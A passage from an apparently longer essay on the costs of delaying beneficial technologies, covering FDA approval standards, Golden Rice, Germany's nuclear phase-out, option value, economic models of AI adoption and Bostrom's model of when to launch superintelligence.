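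His comparison with Britain is stronger evidence. In 1960–61, 13% more new drugs came onto the market in the United States than in Britain, but in 1966–71, 48% fewer did. If the easy discoveries had run out, Britain should have been affected too. Still, the comparison can't show that the law caused the loss of all the missing drugs.

A more serious problem is that Peltzman left the law's effects on safety to a separate study. His figure of 5 to 10 per cent therefore compares the value of the lost drugs with the money saved on useless ones, but not with any deaths or injuries the law prevented. It also measures the loss from drugs that never arrived, rather than the loss from delaying a known drug by a year.

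### How strict a trial should be

A regulator can make a trial more reliable by demanding stronger evidence or enrolling more patients, but both can also harm patients. The FDA's usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be to minimise expected harm to patients.

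*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) compares the harm from approving a useless drug that has side effects with the harm from rejecting one that works. It also counts the harm from delay, since each extra patient in a trial delays the drug for everyone who needs it. With 1,000 patients in each half of the trial, delaying a drug that works does 4 per cent as much harm as rejecting it.

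The best approval standard depends on the disease. On a scale where death is 1, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the average severity of pancreatic cancer at 0.71, prostate cancer at 0.05 and side effects at 0.07. Someone with pancreatic cancer has little to lose by trying a drug that might not work. In the 2019 version of the paper, the optimal probability of approving a useless drug is between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The FDA's single standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

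Those figures rest on assumptions that others could reasonably reject. The 2015 version uses the same side-effect figure for every drug, although some cancer drugs are much more toxic than others. It also assumes that half the drugs entering these trials work. If so, about 22 per cent of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would be useless. If only one in ten worked and the regulator kept the same standard, the figure would be 72 per cent. Doctors would then struggle to tell which approved drugs to prescribe, and the regulator would need a stricter standard.

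The FDA has since loosened its rules in another way, and will normally ask for one rigorous study of a new drug instead of two (The Independent, *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals*, 2026). Congress had already made this possible in 1997, and many recent drugs reached the market with only one pivotal study, according to BioPharma Dive, so the change will save less time than the announcement suggests. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

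Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing each of two independent trials. If it would have needed to pass both but now needs only a single trial, its chance of passing rises from one in 1,600 to one in 40. If Isakov and colleagues are right, requiring two trials was far too strict even for prostate cancer, but requiring one is slightly too lenient.

### Golden Rice

Researchers developed Golden Rice in 1999 by adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated what India lost by not introducing the rice between 2002 and 2012.

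They started with a pessimistic forecast from earlier research, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of the 2.3 million years of healthy life that India loses to vitamin A deficiency each year, or roughly 9 per cent. They then took an S-shaped adoption curve and delayed it by ten years. Without discounting, the delay loses about 2 million years of healthy life, as B × D predicts. A 3 per cent discount rate reduces the loss to 1.4 million.

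The 1.4 million are years, not deaths, so it would be wrong to say that the delay killed that many people. But about three-quarters of the expected benefit came from preventing harms that no later treatment could reverse, mainly children's deaths and blindness, so introducing the rice later could not undo those harms for the children who had already suffered them.

The main dispute is about when the rice was ready. Wesseler and Zilberman assume that farmers could have planted it in 2002 and blame regulation for the delay. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that plant breeders in the Philippines were still struggling to produce lines that yielded well enough. The first version also contained far less beta-carotene than the one that followed in 2005. If India couldn't have used the rice before 2007, the undiscounted loss is about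 1 million years instead of 2 million, and if the rice wasn't ready by 2012, regulation caused no loss in that decade.

Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated that the delay made sense only if India's government feared costs of at least $1.7 billion, or $11.6 billion with a more optimistic forecast of the benefits. These figures don't show whether such fears were justified.

Campaigners have made much larger claims. Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity* says that about eight million children died of vitamin A deficiency during 12 years of delay, and asks whether opponents of genetically modified food are partly responsible. If the rice had reduced those deaths by 9 per cent, as forecast for India, it would have saved about 700,000 children. Even that is probably too high, because many of the children lived in places where people eat little rice.

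The delay may yet become a permanent loss. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

### Germany's nuclear power stations

Germany gave up an existing technology early. The loss from closing a power station D years before the end of its useful life is about B × D, the same as from opening it D years late.

After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, the German government closed almost half of the country's nuclear plants and planned to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. Over 70 per cent of that came from deaths caused by air pollution from the extra coal Germany burned. An early summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the deaths at 1,100 a year.

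They used hourly records from power stations and machine learning to work out which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. In 2017, according to Winters, *The Unintended Consequences*, nuclear plants produced 53 terawatt-hours less than they would have without the phase-out. Coal plants produced 35 terawatt-hours more, gas plants produced 8 more, and Germany's net electricity exports were 10 lower.

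The phase-out also reduced the risk of an accident. The closed reactors would have been as deadly as the extra pollution only if they had something like a one in a hundred chance each year of an accident that killed 110,000 people. An accident would also drive people from their homes, but Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of the savings from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were far below $12 billion.

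They assume that wind, solar and other sources would have produced the same amount of power without the phase-out. Supporters of the policy can reply that it encouraged Germany to build renewables faster. If these sources would have produced 10 per cent less without it, the estimate of extra fossil power and lost exports would fall by about a third. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the cost still comes from deaths due to pollution.

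### Why the victims of delay are harder to see

Nobody can name the 1,100 people a year who died because of the extra coal, because many people would have died of the same heart and lung diseases anyway. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. If an approved drug kills a patient, her doctor knows what she took and when, and her family may sue. But a patient who dies before a delayed drug arrives dies of her disease, as everybody expected, and nobody can be sure that the drug would have saved her.

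Officials also suffer more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a new drug. Committees had often investigated its approvals.

Peltzman found what may be a similar pattern in hospitals. A year after their introduction, new drugs from just before the 1962 law made up 14 per cent of sales outside hospitals but less than 6 per cent inside them. Three years later the difference had almost disappeared. He suggested that large institutions might be cautious because a wrong decision would affect many patients and attract publicity, although he thought slow committees could also explain the difference.

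The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* treats the drugs that never arrived after 1962 as a disaster that people overlook. That is fair, but caution also benefits people who don't know it. Many Americans born around 1961 have normal limbs because Kelsey held up thalidomide, and hardly any of them can be sure of it. The victims of delay are also sometimes visible. In 1988, people with AIDS, who knew exactly which drugs they were waiting for, protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency later sped up access to drugs for fatal diseases.

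An official who responds mainly to complaints and scandals will probably be too slow to approve new drugs. She can correct for this by estimating deaths from waiting the same way she estimates deaths from side effects. But she shouldn't assume that faster is better, since an analysis by Isakov and colleagues suggests that the usual standard for approval is already too loose for some diseases.

### A hundred and seventy thousand deaths a day

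Bostrom writes that without superintelligence, 170,000 people will keep dying every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He is describing the world as it is without the technology. Each day's delay to AI would cause 170,000 deaths only if AI were certain to prevent every death, nothing else could prevent any of them, and each day's delay meant a full day without the benefits.

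The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when these assumptions are relaxed one at a time.

| Assumption | Lives lost per day of delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 170,000 |
| It could prevent only half of them | 85,000 |
| The chance that it succeeds is 60 per cent | 51,000 |
| Other research would prevent 40 per cent of these deaths anyway | 30,600 |
| Each day's delay costs half a day of use | 15,300 |

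The corrected figure is 9 per cent of the original, but it still comes to more than five million lives lost for a year's delay. The result is very sensitive to the sizes of the four corrections because they multiply. A day's delay would lose about 112,000 lives if each correction left 90 per cent of the previous figure, but only about 270 if each left 20 per cent.

The share of deaths that AI could prevent depends on what kind of AI people mean. A system that found better cancer drugs would do nothing for most people who die in wars or road accidents. The estimated chance of success has to reflect the possibility that AI fails to produce the cures, or produces a disaster instead. The allowance for other research has to include work done with existing AI systems.

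The estimate that each day's delay means half a day less use is also only a guess. If the cures would have to wait for clinical trials or new factories anyway, a short delay to the AI may hardly affect when patients get them. Bostrom himself notes that superintelligence may arrive through gradual improvements, in which case a pause would delay only the benefits of the next improvements.

Even an accurate count of deaths leaves out how long people would have lived. A man of 85 whom AI saves from a heart attack may die of something else at 88, whereas a child it saves from malaria may live another 70 years. If AI could stop ageing, both might live far longer, and counting deaths would greatly understate the loss from a delay.

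The deaths caused by a delay would also occur when the cures would have been in use, not during the pause. If AI would otherwise produce a cure in 2040, and a one-year pause in 2026 pushes it back to 2041, the extra deaths occur mainly from 2040 onwards. Today's death rate is therefore only a rough guide to how many people would die, because the population will be older by then and ordinary medicine will probably be better.

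The number of lives lost also depends on who pauses. If one company pauses while its rivals continue, each day of its pause might delay the cures by only an hour. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, about 1,300 lives would be lost for each day of the pause.

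## When waiting is worth its cost

Frances Kelsey's delay protected American children because news about thalidomide arrived from Europe while she waited. If nobody had learned anything in that time, she would have faced the same decision later with the same evidence, and the delay would only have kept a sedative from patients.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this kind of choice. A government can build in a wilderness valley now or later, but once it has built there it can't bring the wilderness back. If people are likely to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, that prospect gives the government an additional reason to postpone building. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible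 commitment. This value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but not on any dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares it with the similar option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found in investments that a company can't undo.

### Adopt now or wait a year

Suppose a new technology has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 100 units and a 30 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. Waiting a year would reduce the possible benefit to 90.

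| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 0.7 × 90 | 63 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 | 18 |
| Adopt now, if reversing course limits the loss to 5 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 5 | 68.5 |

Adopting the technology now does more good than harm in expectation, so an agent who overlooks the option of waiting might adopt it. But if the agent will learn within the year whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 38 units more than adopting now, because the agent then adopts it only if it is safe. If the agent will learn nothing, waiting is worth 7 units less.

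For an agent who waits, learning the truth is worth 63 − 18 = 45 units, the expected loss she avoids. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this option value from the value of the information in the overall decision. Here the value in the overall decision is only 63 − 25 = 38 units, because without the information she would have adopted at once and had 25.

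Waiting a year can be worthwhile even if the truth might not come out in that time. If the chance that it does is r, waiting is worth 18 + 45r, which is more than 25 when r is above about 16 per cent. If the truth is certain to come out, waiting is still worthwhile even if the delay reduces the benefit by as much as 64 units.

Waiting can stop being worthwhile if adoption is reversible. If adopters would quickly notice any harm and could stop using the technology, adopting now is better than waiting a year, even if the wait is certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful, as long as stopping keeps the loss below about 23 units.

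Delay also causes losses that nobody can undo, such as the deaths of patients who needed the technology during the year. These losses belong in the 10 units lost by waiting. They don't remove the option value, which exists because waiting leaves both choices open. But sometimes an action that looks cautious closes off a choice. A country that shuts its nuclear power stations can't easily reopen them, so option value is a reason to keep them running while people learn more about the risks.

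### The pace of adoption for a whole economy

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to technologies like AI that many industries can use. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector still using it causes damage each year, and some sectors can't switch back to the old one. Their example is a language model in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it proved harmful to pupils' learning.

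In the model, the damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, since a better AI system can write better disinformation. In its main version, the damage is also at least as large as everything the technology produces, so every sector that can switch back should do so.

People in the model learn about the danger simply because time passes. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will happen, given that none has happened yet, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if one is coming. Each quiet year is a little good news, and Bayes' rule gives

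dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent and suppose a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to 8.4 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3.3 per cent after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλ is the yearly risk of a disaster and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain a trapped sector's yearly loss, which is the old technology's output plus the yearly damage δQ_N, minus the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g adds up these growing losses over the whole future.

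Sectors should adopt a new technology at different times because a disaster would do more damage in some than in others. Those with the least potential for damage should adopt first, and others should follow as the estimated probability of disaster, μ, falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If all the sectors adopted at once and the disaster happened, many would be unable to return to the old technology.

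For their main illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman choose a discount rate of 4 per cent and let the old technology improve by 2 per cent a year. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors can't switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, every sector should be using it after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

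### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

Counterintuitively, society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, partly because the possible damage also grows faster, and partly because the future benefits are so large that losing a few years of them hardly affects the total. Acemoglu and Lensman call the reason for waiting a precautionary motive, but it follows from expected value alone, without the precautionary principle.

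Under the formula, damage that starts at one unit a year and grows with the technology for ever is equivalent to a loss of 71 units today if the growth rate is 2.6 per cent, and 500 units if it is 3.8 per cent.

Faster growth can still justify more adoption in the early years, because the new technology becomes much better than the old one sooner. With the figures above, the best policy puts the faster-growing technology in about 5 per cent of sectors after 20 years, compared with 3 per cent for the slower-growing one. After 40 years the order is reversed, with 30 per cent for the faster technology and 78 per cent for the slower one.

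The result depends heavily on the discount rate. The figure of 500 is so large because 3.8 per cent is very close to 4. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and everything else unchanged, the faster technology should reach every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36, so the surprising result would disappear in this example. A consequentialist who agrees with Sidgwick that the date of a benefit doesn't matter can't use the formula, because without discounting the totals are infinite.

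The case for waiting also depends on the assumption that damage grows with the technology's quality. In the appendix to their working paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) calculate what happens if damage stays constant while the technology improves. Faster progress then calls for faster adoption, and the new technology spreads much sooner. Faster progress also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, although these should still adopt gradually.

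Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the feared dangers of AI would grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks, although a better system can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Their account of learning is less convincing for a technology that keeps changing, because they treat the yearly risk as the same for early and late versions. If the early versions are too weak to cause a disaster, twenty years without one are little evidence that the stronger versions that follow are safe, and people who follow the formula will become confident too soon.

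### When companies don't pay for the damage

A company deciding when to adopt the technology has reason to count only the damage it would suffer itself, so it adopts too early. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume each firm bears the square root of the full damage, so a firm whose sector does damage equal to four times its output bears only half of it. Every sector then adopts the faster technology after about 40 years, while the best policy would take almost 60.

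Companies may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Social media platforms could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it did terrible damage to democracy. They would then be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be among the last.

The argument that firms move too fast assumes that they keep all the benefits. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that incentives to innovate are usually too weak, and that excessive regulation of AI would weaken them further and reduce experimentation. A firm that kept half of the benefits and bore half of the damage would adopt at the right time. Ignored damage therefore justifies slowing a firm down only if the share of the damage that falls on other people is larger than the share of the benefits that goes to them.

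If companies do keep the benefits, a tax on using the technology can correct their incentives. The right tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. In the sector that does damage of four times its output, where firms bear half the damage, the tax with the slower technology should start at 71 per cent of the output from the new technology and fall to 12 per cent after 40 years without a disaster. With a separate tax for each sector, the government could achieve exactly the best path of adoption.

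Few governments could work out all those taxes. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt. If the most dangerous sectors are the ones whose firms have the least to lose, the best uniform tax prevents adoption in all sectors until a certain date and then allows it in all of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with little potential for damage may use the technology freely, and the others must wait until a fixed date. When firms ignore part of the damage in every sector, some rule of this kind always does better in the model than no regulation, and combining it with a tax does better still. The regulator needs to know which uses are most dangerous, but not the exact damage from each. The European Union's AI Act similarly sets stricter rules for high-risk uses, such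 as running critical infrastructure.

### When people have to use a technology to learn about it

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that people may discover some harms of AI only by using it widely, and that this can be a reason to adopt it sooner. He questions the assumption that people can learn about harms simply by waiting, which Arrow and Fisher had also made about wilderness. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this kind of learning "independent learning".

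Suppose a technology brings 10 units of benefit a year if every sector uses it, and there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does 30 units of harm a year. Its expected value in the first year is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, so people who couldn't learn whether it was harmful would not use it. In Gans's model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of noticing this in the first year equals the share of sectors using it. The table gives the expected total over two years, without discounting.

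| Sectors using it in year 1 | If they can stop | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.75 | 1 |
| All | 6 | −1 |

If everyone adopts the technology and can stop, they lose 0.5 in expectation in the first year and find out whether it is harmful. There is a 65 per cent chance that it is safe, so they gain 6.5 in expectation in the second year. If they can't stop, finding out doesn't help them, and they lose 0.5 in expectation each year. A trial in half the sectors is then the best of the three choices. It is still a gamble, because there is a 17.5 per cent chance that people will find the technology harmful and half the sectors will be unable to stop using it.

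In this example the decision-maker starts out slightly pessimistic. An optimist, who expects the technology to do more good than harm, would adopt it everywhere if nobody could learn more about it. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes the optimist more cautious, because a smaller trial may reveal any harm before every sector is stuck with the technology.

Gans calls it "lab learning" when tests reveal the harm without any adoption. Such tests don't affect how much of the technology people should use in the first year if adoption is reversible, but they give an optimist a reason to wait if it is irreversible. This agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman, so Gans disagrees with them mainly about where the evidence comes from.

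Thalidomide fits both accounts. Kelsey could learn about the drug without approving it, so the information didn't depend on her decision. But it did depend on European doctors having prescribed the drug to pregnant women. If every country had waited for the others, and nobody had invented better tests, nobody would have learned anything from the delay. A country that delays AI can similarly learn from countries that don't, but the world as a whole can't rely on this.

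Laboratory tests seem better suited to some harms of AI than to others. Before releasing a system, researchers can check whether it will help someone write malicious software, but it is much harder to test how it will change people's behaviour over several years. Gans's example is education, where AI may make essays useless for assessment and discourage pupils, but may also give them personal tuition. A short trial might find the first effect and miss the second. A social media algorithm may look harmless at first and have much wider effects once millions use it.

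But learning from use doesn't always require large-scale use. Gans assumes that a trial half the size is half as likely to reveal the harm. In practice, a trial in 200 schools may show almost as much about pupils' learning as adoption by every school in the country, with far fewer children at risk. A small trial is likely to miss a rare harm, though. If a system seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding a case. Acemoglu and Lensman recognize that early use in a few sectors could help people learn, and they suggest studying such experiments in further work. They also warn that early adoption could increase the risk.

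### Correcting the harm afterwards

Governments can reduce the harm from mistakes with a technology by preparing for them. Gans suggests better cybersecurity, social insurance for workers whose jobs disappear, and a library of documents with dates that nobody can alter, so that people could recognise forged historical records. If people must use a technology to learn about its harms, and its adoption can be reversed, such preparations reduce the need to adopt it early to learn about it, because there is less harm to discover.

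A mistake is also easier to correct when another technology is ready. The main historical examples in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024, revised January 2025) are mistakes that governments had to correct later. The American chemist Thomas Midgley invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon, which damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually moved people to substitutes for both. Nuclear power was harder to redirect. Companies built light-water reactors because the designs had already been developed for submarines, and other designs fell too far behind to replace them easily.

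Replacing a harmful technology doesn't undo all the harm it has done. Drivers used leaded petrol for about half a century before the United States began to phase it out, and removing the lead did not reverse the brain damage it had already done to children. In the earlier example, this is the difference between limiting a loss to 5 units and limiting it to 100.

Gans compares four ways of regulating two competing technologies when people know that one is harmful but may still be unsure about the other. Suppose the current version of the harmful technology brings 10 units of benefit and does 15 of harm. The next version would bring 20 units of benefit and do the same harm. A ban on research is the worst policy, because companies go on using the current version. A ban on use prevents that but also blocks the next version, which would do 5 units more good than harm. A tax of 15 units stops companies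 from using the current version and still gives researchers a reason to develop the next one.

Liability, which makes those responsible pay after harm occurs, does at least as well as the tax in this model. Gans assumes that, for practical reasons, a regulator can tax only known harms. A company that may have to pay later must also consider harms that nobody has proved yet, so it is more careful with the second technology.

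This ranking depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were 25 units, even the next version would do more harm than good, and the case for a ban would be much stronger. If the harm doubled along with the benefit, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the next version would do 30 units of harm and research would only make things worse.

Companies may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A firm with assets of £1 billion has too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost other people £20 billion. Gans allows for limited liability, but in his main case the firm's gains always cover at least half of the harm. If the harm were much larger, the threat of paying afterwards would deter firms less. He also calls it optimistic to suppose that governments will impose liability, and thinks bans are easier to introduce.

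Liability can discourage useful inventions too. In his paper on learning, Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. This shows that a rule about paying damages later can affect what companies do now. The change wasn't necessarily bad, since some of the lost implants might have been dangerous.

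Some libertarians prefer even less regulation. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", in which governments mostly enforce existing laws and help industries agree on voluntary standards. This approach gives companies the right incentives only if existing laws make them pay for the new harms. Otherwise they have the same reason to adopt new technology too early as the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

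### What to measure

To choose between these models, researchers first need to know how people discover harms. They could list past harms from software, drugs and other products, and record whether tests or ordinary use revealed each one and how many people had used the product by then. If tests before release revealed most of the harms, there is a good case for waiting while researchers do more tests, but if most appeared only in use, small, early trials look better.

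It would also help to know how easily people can stop using AI. A company or school could turn off a system for a month and measure how much less work gets done. Researchers would have to repeat this test as people came to depend on the system more, and separately estimate how much harm would continue after people stopped using it.

Researchers could test whether damage grows with quality by comparing successive versions of a system. They would need to know whether the newer version does more harm when misused, after allowing for better defences, and whether its benefits have grown more than the harm has. They could also estimate what share of past harm companies paid for and what share of the benefits went to other people.

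Acemoglu and Lensman admit that the values in their model are hugely uncertain. They got their 20 per cent chance of disaster by doubling a survey estimate of about 10 per cent for existential risk, to include lesser harms as well. But the worst damage in their illustration is five times a sector's output, which is far less than extinction. The estimate of 40 to 60 years therefore shows how the model works, and governments shouldn't use it as a timetable.

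Rough measurements may still be enough for a decision. In the adopt-or-wait example, if the loss is irreversible, the agent only needs to know whether her chance of learning the truth in a year is above or below 16 per cent.

Human extinction is an exception to the case for learning from use, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Useful evidence about that danger has to come from tests, theory, or smaller accidents that people survive.

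## Timing a dangerous technology for people now alive

While researchers work to make superintelligence safer, people it might have saved will die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how long people now alive should want to wait.

He adopts the narrow person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. Other writers have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He objects that not building it wouldn't make anyone safe, because everyone alive today will die within decades. He compares the choice instead to that of a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her at once, but without it she has only months to live, and she may do best to wait a little if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

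### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. He assumes people now have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, so people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

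If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, for example, people could still expect 140 years on average.

The limit would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years. The calculation assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred got it and the rest kept their 40 years, the limit would be about 25 per cent. The calculation also counts a failed launch as zero, although some failures could be worse than death, such as lasting servitude to a machine or to the people who control it. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

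Even when launching now is better than never launching, launching later may be better still. Similarly, the council's by-pass was the wrong choice even though it did more good than harm.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety work makes a launch less dangerous each year, but some people die before it happens. The delay that gives people the highest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

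- t* is the best delay, in years.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. After t years the remaining risk is p₀e^(−rt).
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once.

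If life expectancy is 40 years before the launch and 1,400 after it, m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

| Risk today | Expression in brackets | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | None | 5% |
| 20% | 1.07 | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.68 | 9.4 years | 19% |

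Both delayed launches take place at a risk of about 19 per cent, because the best moment to stop waiting depends only on what another year would gain and lose from then on. At 19 per cent, another year of safety work makes success about 2 percentage points more likely. In the same year 2.5 per cent of people die, and about four in five of them would have lived through the launch, so waiting takes a very long life from about 2 per cent of people. At higher risks the gain in safety is larger than this loss, and at lower risks it is smaller. A launch that starts at 50 per cent simply takes longer to reach the same point. In symbols, people should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

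(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

which doesn't contain p₀.

This also answers the worry that people who reapplied the rule each year would postpone the launch forever. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, after one year the best remaining delay is 8.4 years, and after two years it is 7.4.

The launch date matters much more when the risk is 50 per cent than when it is 20 per cent. At 50 per cent, launching immediately gives people 700 years on average. Waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910, although a fifth of those now alive die before the launch. At 20 per cent, waiting eight months adds less than one year to an average of 1,120.

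Very fast or very slow safety work shortens the best delay. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 90 per cent a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Long delays are best when the risk is very high and falls slowly. For a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the rule gives about 31 years. Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for this case, which looks like an error.

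### How fast people die

The model's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by 40, which gives the right average lifespan only if people die at a constant rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76 per cent of the world's population now dies each year, roughly a third of the model's rate. Over ten years, 22 per cent of the people now alive would die in the model, compared with about 7 per cent at the present rate.

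Bostrom doesn't try the lower figure. Putting it into his rule, with everything else unchanged, gives these delays:

| Risk today | Delay if 2.5% die each year | Delay if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The risk at a delayed launch falls from 19 to 6 per cent.

A constant death rate of 0.76 per cent a year is too low for a long wait, because the people now alive will get older. If it never rose, they would live for another 130 years on average. The decision depends on the death rate when the launch is due. If that had risen to 1 per cent a year, the best delay starting from a risk of 20 per cent would be between eight and nine years. A proper estimate would use death rates for each age group, but the result would probably be much closer to eight years than to eight months.

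The appendices to Bostrom's paper don't correct this. One of them lets the death rate change when the technology becomes available, but none lets it rise gradually as people age.

The death rate could also fall without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would soon cut age-related decline by 90 per cent. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. Some critics think he should have estimated how likely such treatments are, instead of leaving them as a side case. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but has been slow so far.

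### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years |
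| Some aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting matters most when safety work is slow. If a risk of 50 per cent falls by only 1 per cent a year, discounting raises the best delay from nothing to 29 years. But if life after the launch would be much better than life today, discounting can shorten the best delay, since people who discount the future also dislike waiting for the improvement.

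The prospect of better lives strengthens the case for launching sooner only to a limited extent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, people should still wait if the risk of failure is above about 34 per cent, even if life after the launch would be a million times better. They would lose that better life if the launch failed, so when the risk is high they do better to reduce it first.

Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom represents this aversion to risk with a curve from health economics on which twice as many years are worth only about 1.67 times as much. Someone with these preferences would want at least a 60 per cent chance of survival before risking her remaining years to double them. Including risk aversion lengthens the delays in the table, but not by much, because the gamble in Bostrom's model offers far more than twice the remaining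 years.

### A pause once the system exists

Safety work probably won't proceed at a steady rate. Until developers have built a superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once it exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects safety work to then progress very rapidly for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. In most of his scenarios, people should pause for a few months or years once the superintelligence exists. In some, they should also build it faster.

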